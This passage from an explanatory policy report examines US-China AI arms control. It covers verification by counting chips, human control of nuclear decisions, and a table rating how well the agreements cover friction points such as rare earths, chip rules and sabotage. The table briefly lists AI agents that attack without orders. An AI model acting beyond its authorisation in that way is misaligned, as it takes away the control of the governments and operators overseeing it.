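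Distinct hardware would probably work better than watermarks, because an army could copy a civilian model and remove the mark. But armed forces want commercial models because they are good at many things, and a model that finds software flaws for a bank can find them for an attacker. Rewarding companies that join with access to government contracts is also a problem, because Chinese companies have no hope of winning American defence contracts. Beijing would have to run a matching scheme, and Washington would have to trust it.

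Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a model is a file that its owner can copy and move. Inspectors could count chips instead, though they would have to find nearly all of them. Suppose each country has a million chips and agrees not to use more than 25,000 for one training run. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of a country's chips, the missing 50,000 are enough for a run twice the permitted size. Inspectors would need to find at least 97.5 percent to rule out a violation. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, so the agreement would have to limit total computation.

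Rented and smuggled chips make the count even harder. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, but the code and data that could show this are what companies most want to hide from competitors. Vaynman and Volpe have argued elsewhere that arms control is hardest for technologies like AI, where military and civilian uses look alike and inspections reveal too much.

Human control is difficult to check too. An inspector might see an officer approve each target without knowing whether the officer had time to think, or whether a software update could remove the approval step. Both governments may still keep to the 2024 statement, because each has its own reasons to keep control of its nuclear weapons. But a government could gain a lot by secretly breaking a limit on AI training. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

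### Which disputes the agreements cover

| Source of friction | What the governments have agreed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that attack without orders | A channel for reporting incidents | Partial; the September texts define no threshold |
| AI in nuclear decisions | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Good for the final decision, poor for warning systems |
| AI in other military operations | Human involvement in major operations, by Bessent's account | Uncertain |
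| Deliberate cyberattacks | No ban; officials could use the channel to ask questions | Weak |
| Criminals and terrorists using AI | Talks on the risks of AI | Discussion only |
| Rare earths | A truce until 10 January 2027, and a Chinese promise to address shortages | Temporary |
| Chips and rented computing power | No shared rules | None |
| Distillation and theft of models | No shared rules | None |
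| Sudden loss of access to a model | No shared rules | None |
| Sabotage of a rival's AI projects | No promise to refrain | None |

The agreements focus on accidents and do least about the commercial disputes that have caused most of the friction so far. The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up after the May summit, handles only "non-sensitive goods", which excludes advanced chips. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention AI chips, although Washington had tightened its controls three days earlier.

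According to the May fact sheet, China will address American concerns about its restrictions on selling equipment for producing and processing rare earths. This little-noticed promise could matter more than most of the AI agreements, because if Beijing sold more of this equipment, American companies could build refineries and magnet factories sooner and China would lose leverage. Beijing therefore has a strong reason to do as little as possible, and it has promised only to "address" the concerns, which it can do without selling much more equipment.

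Washington and Beijing have made no promise about sabotage, and the lack of one, which Mazarr's plan calls for them to make, is more dangerous. In September they promised a military memorandum on crisis communication. It might help them talk after an attack on an AI project, but it would not commit them to refrain from one.
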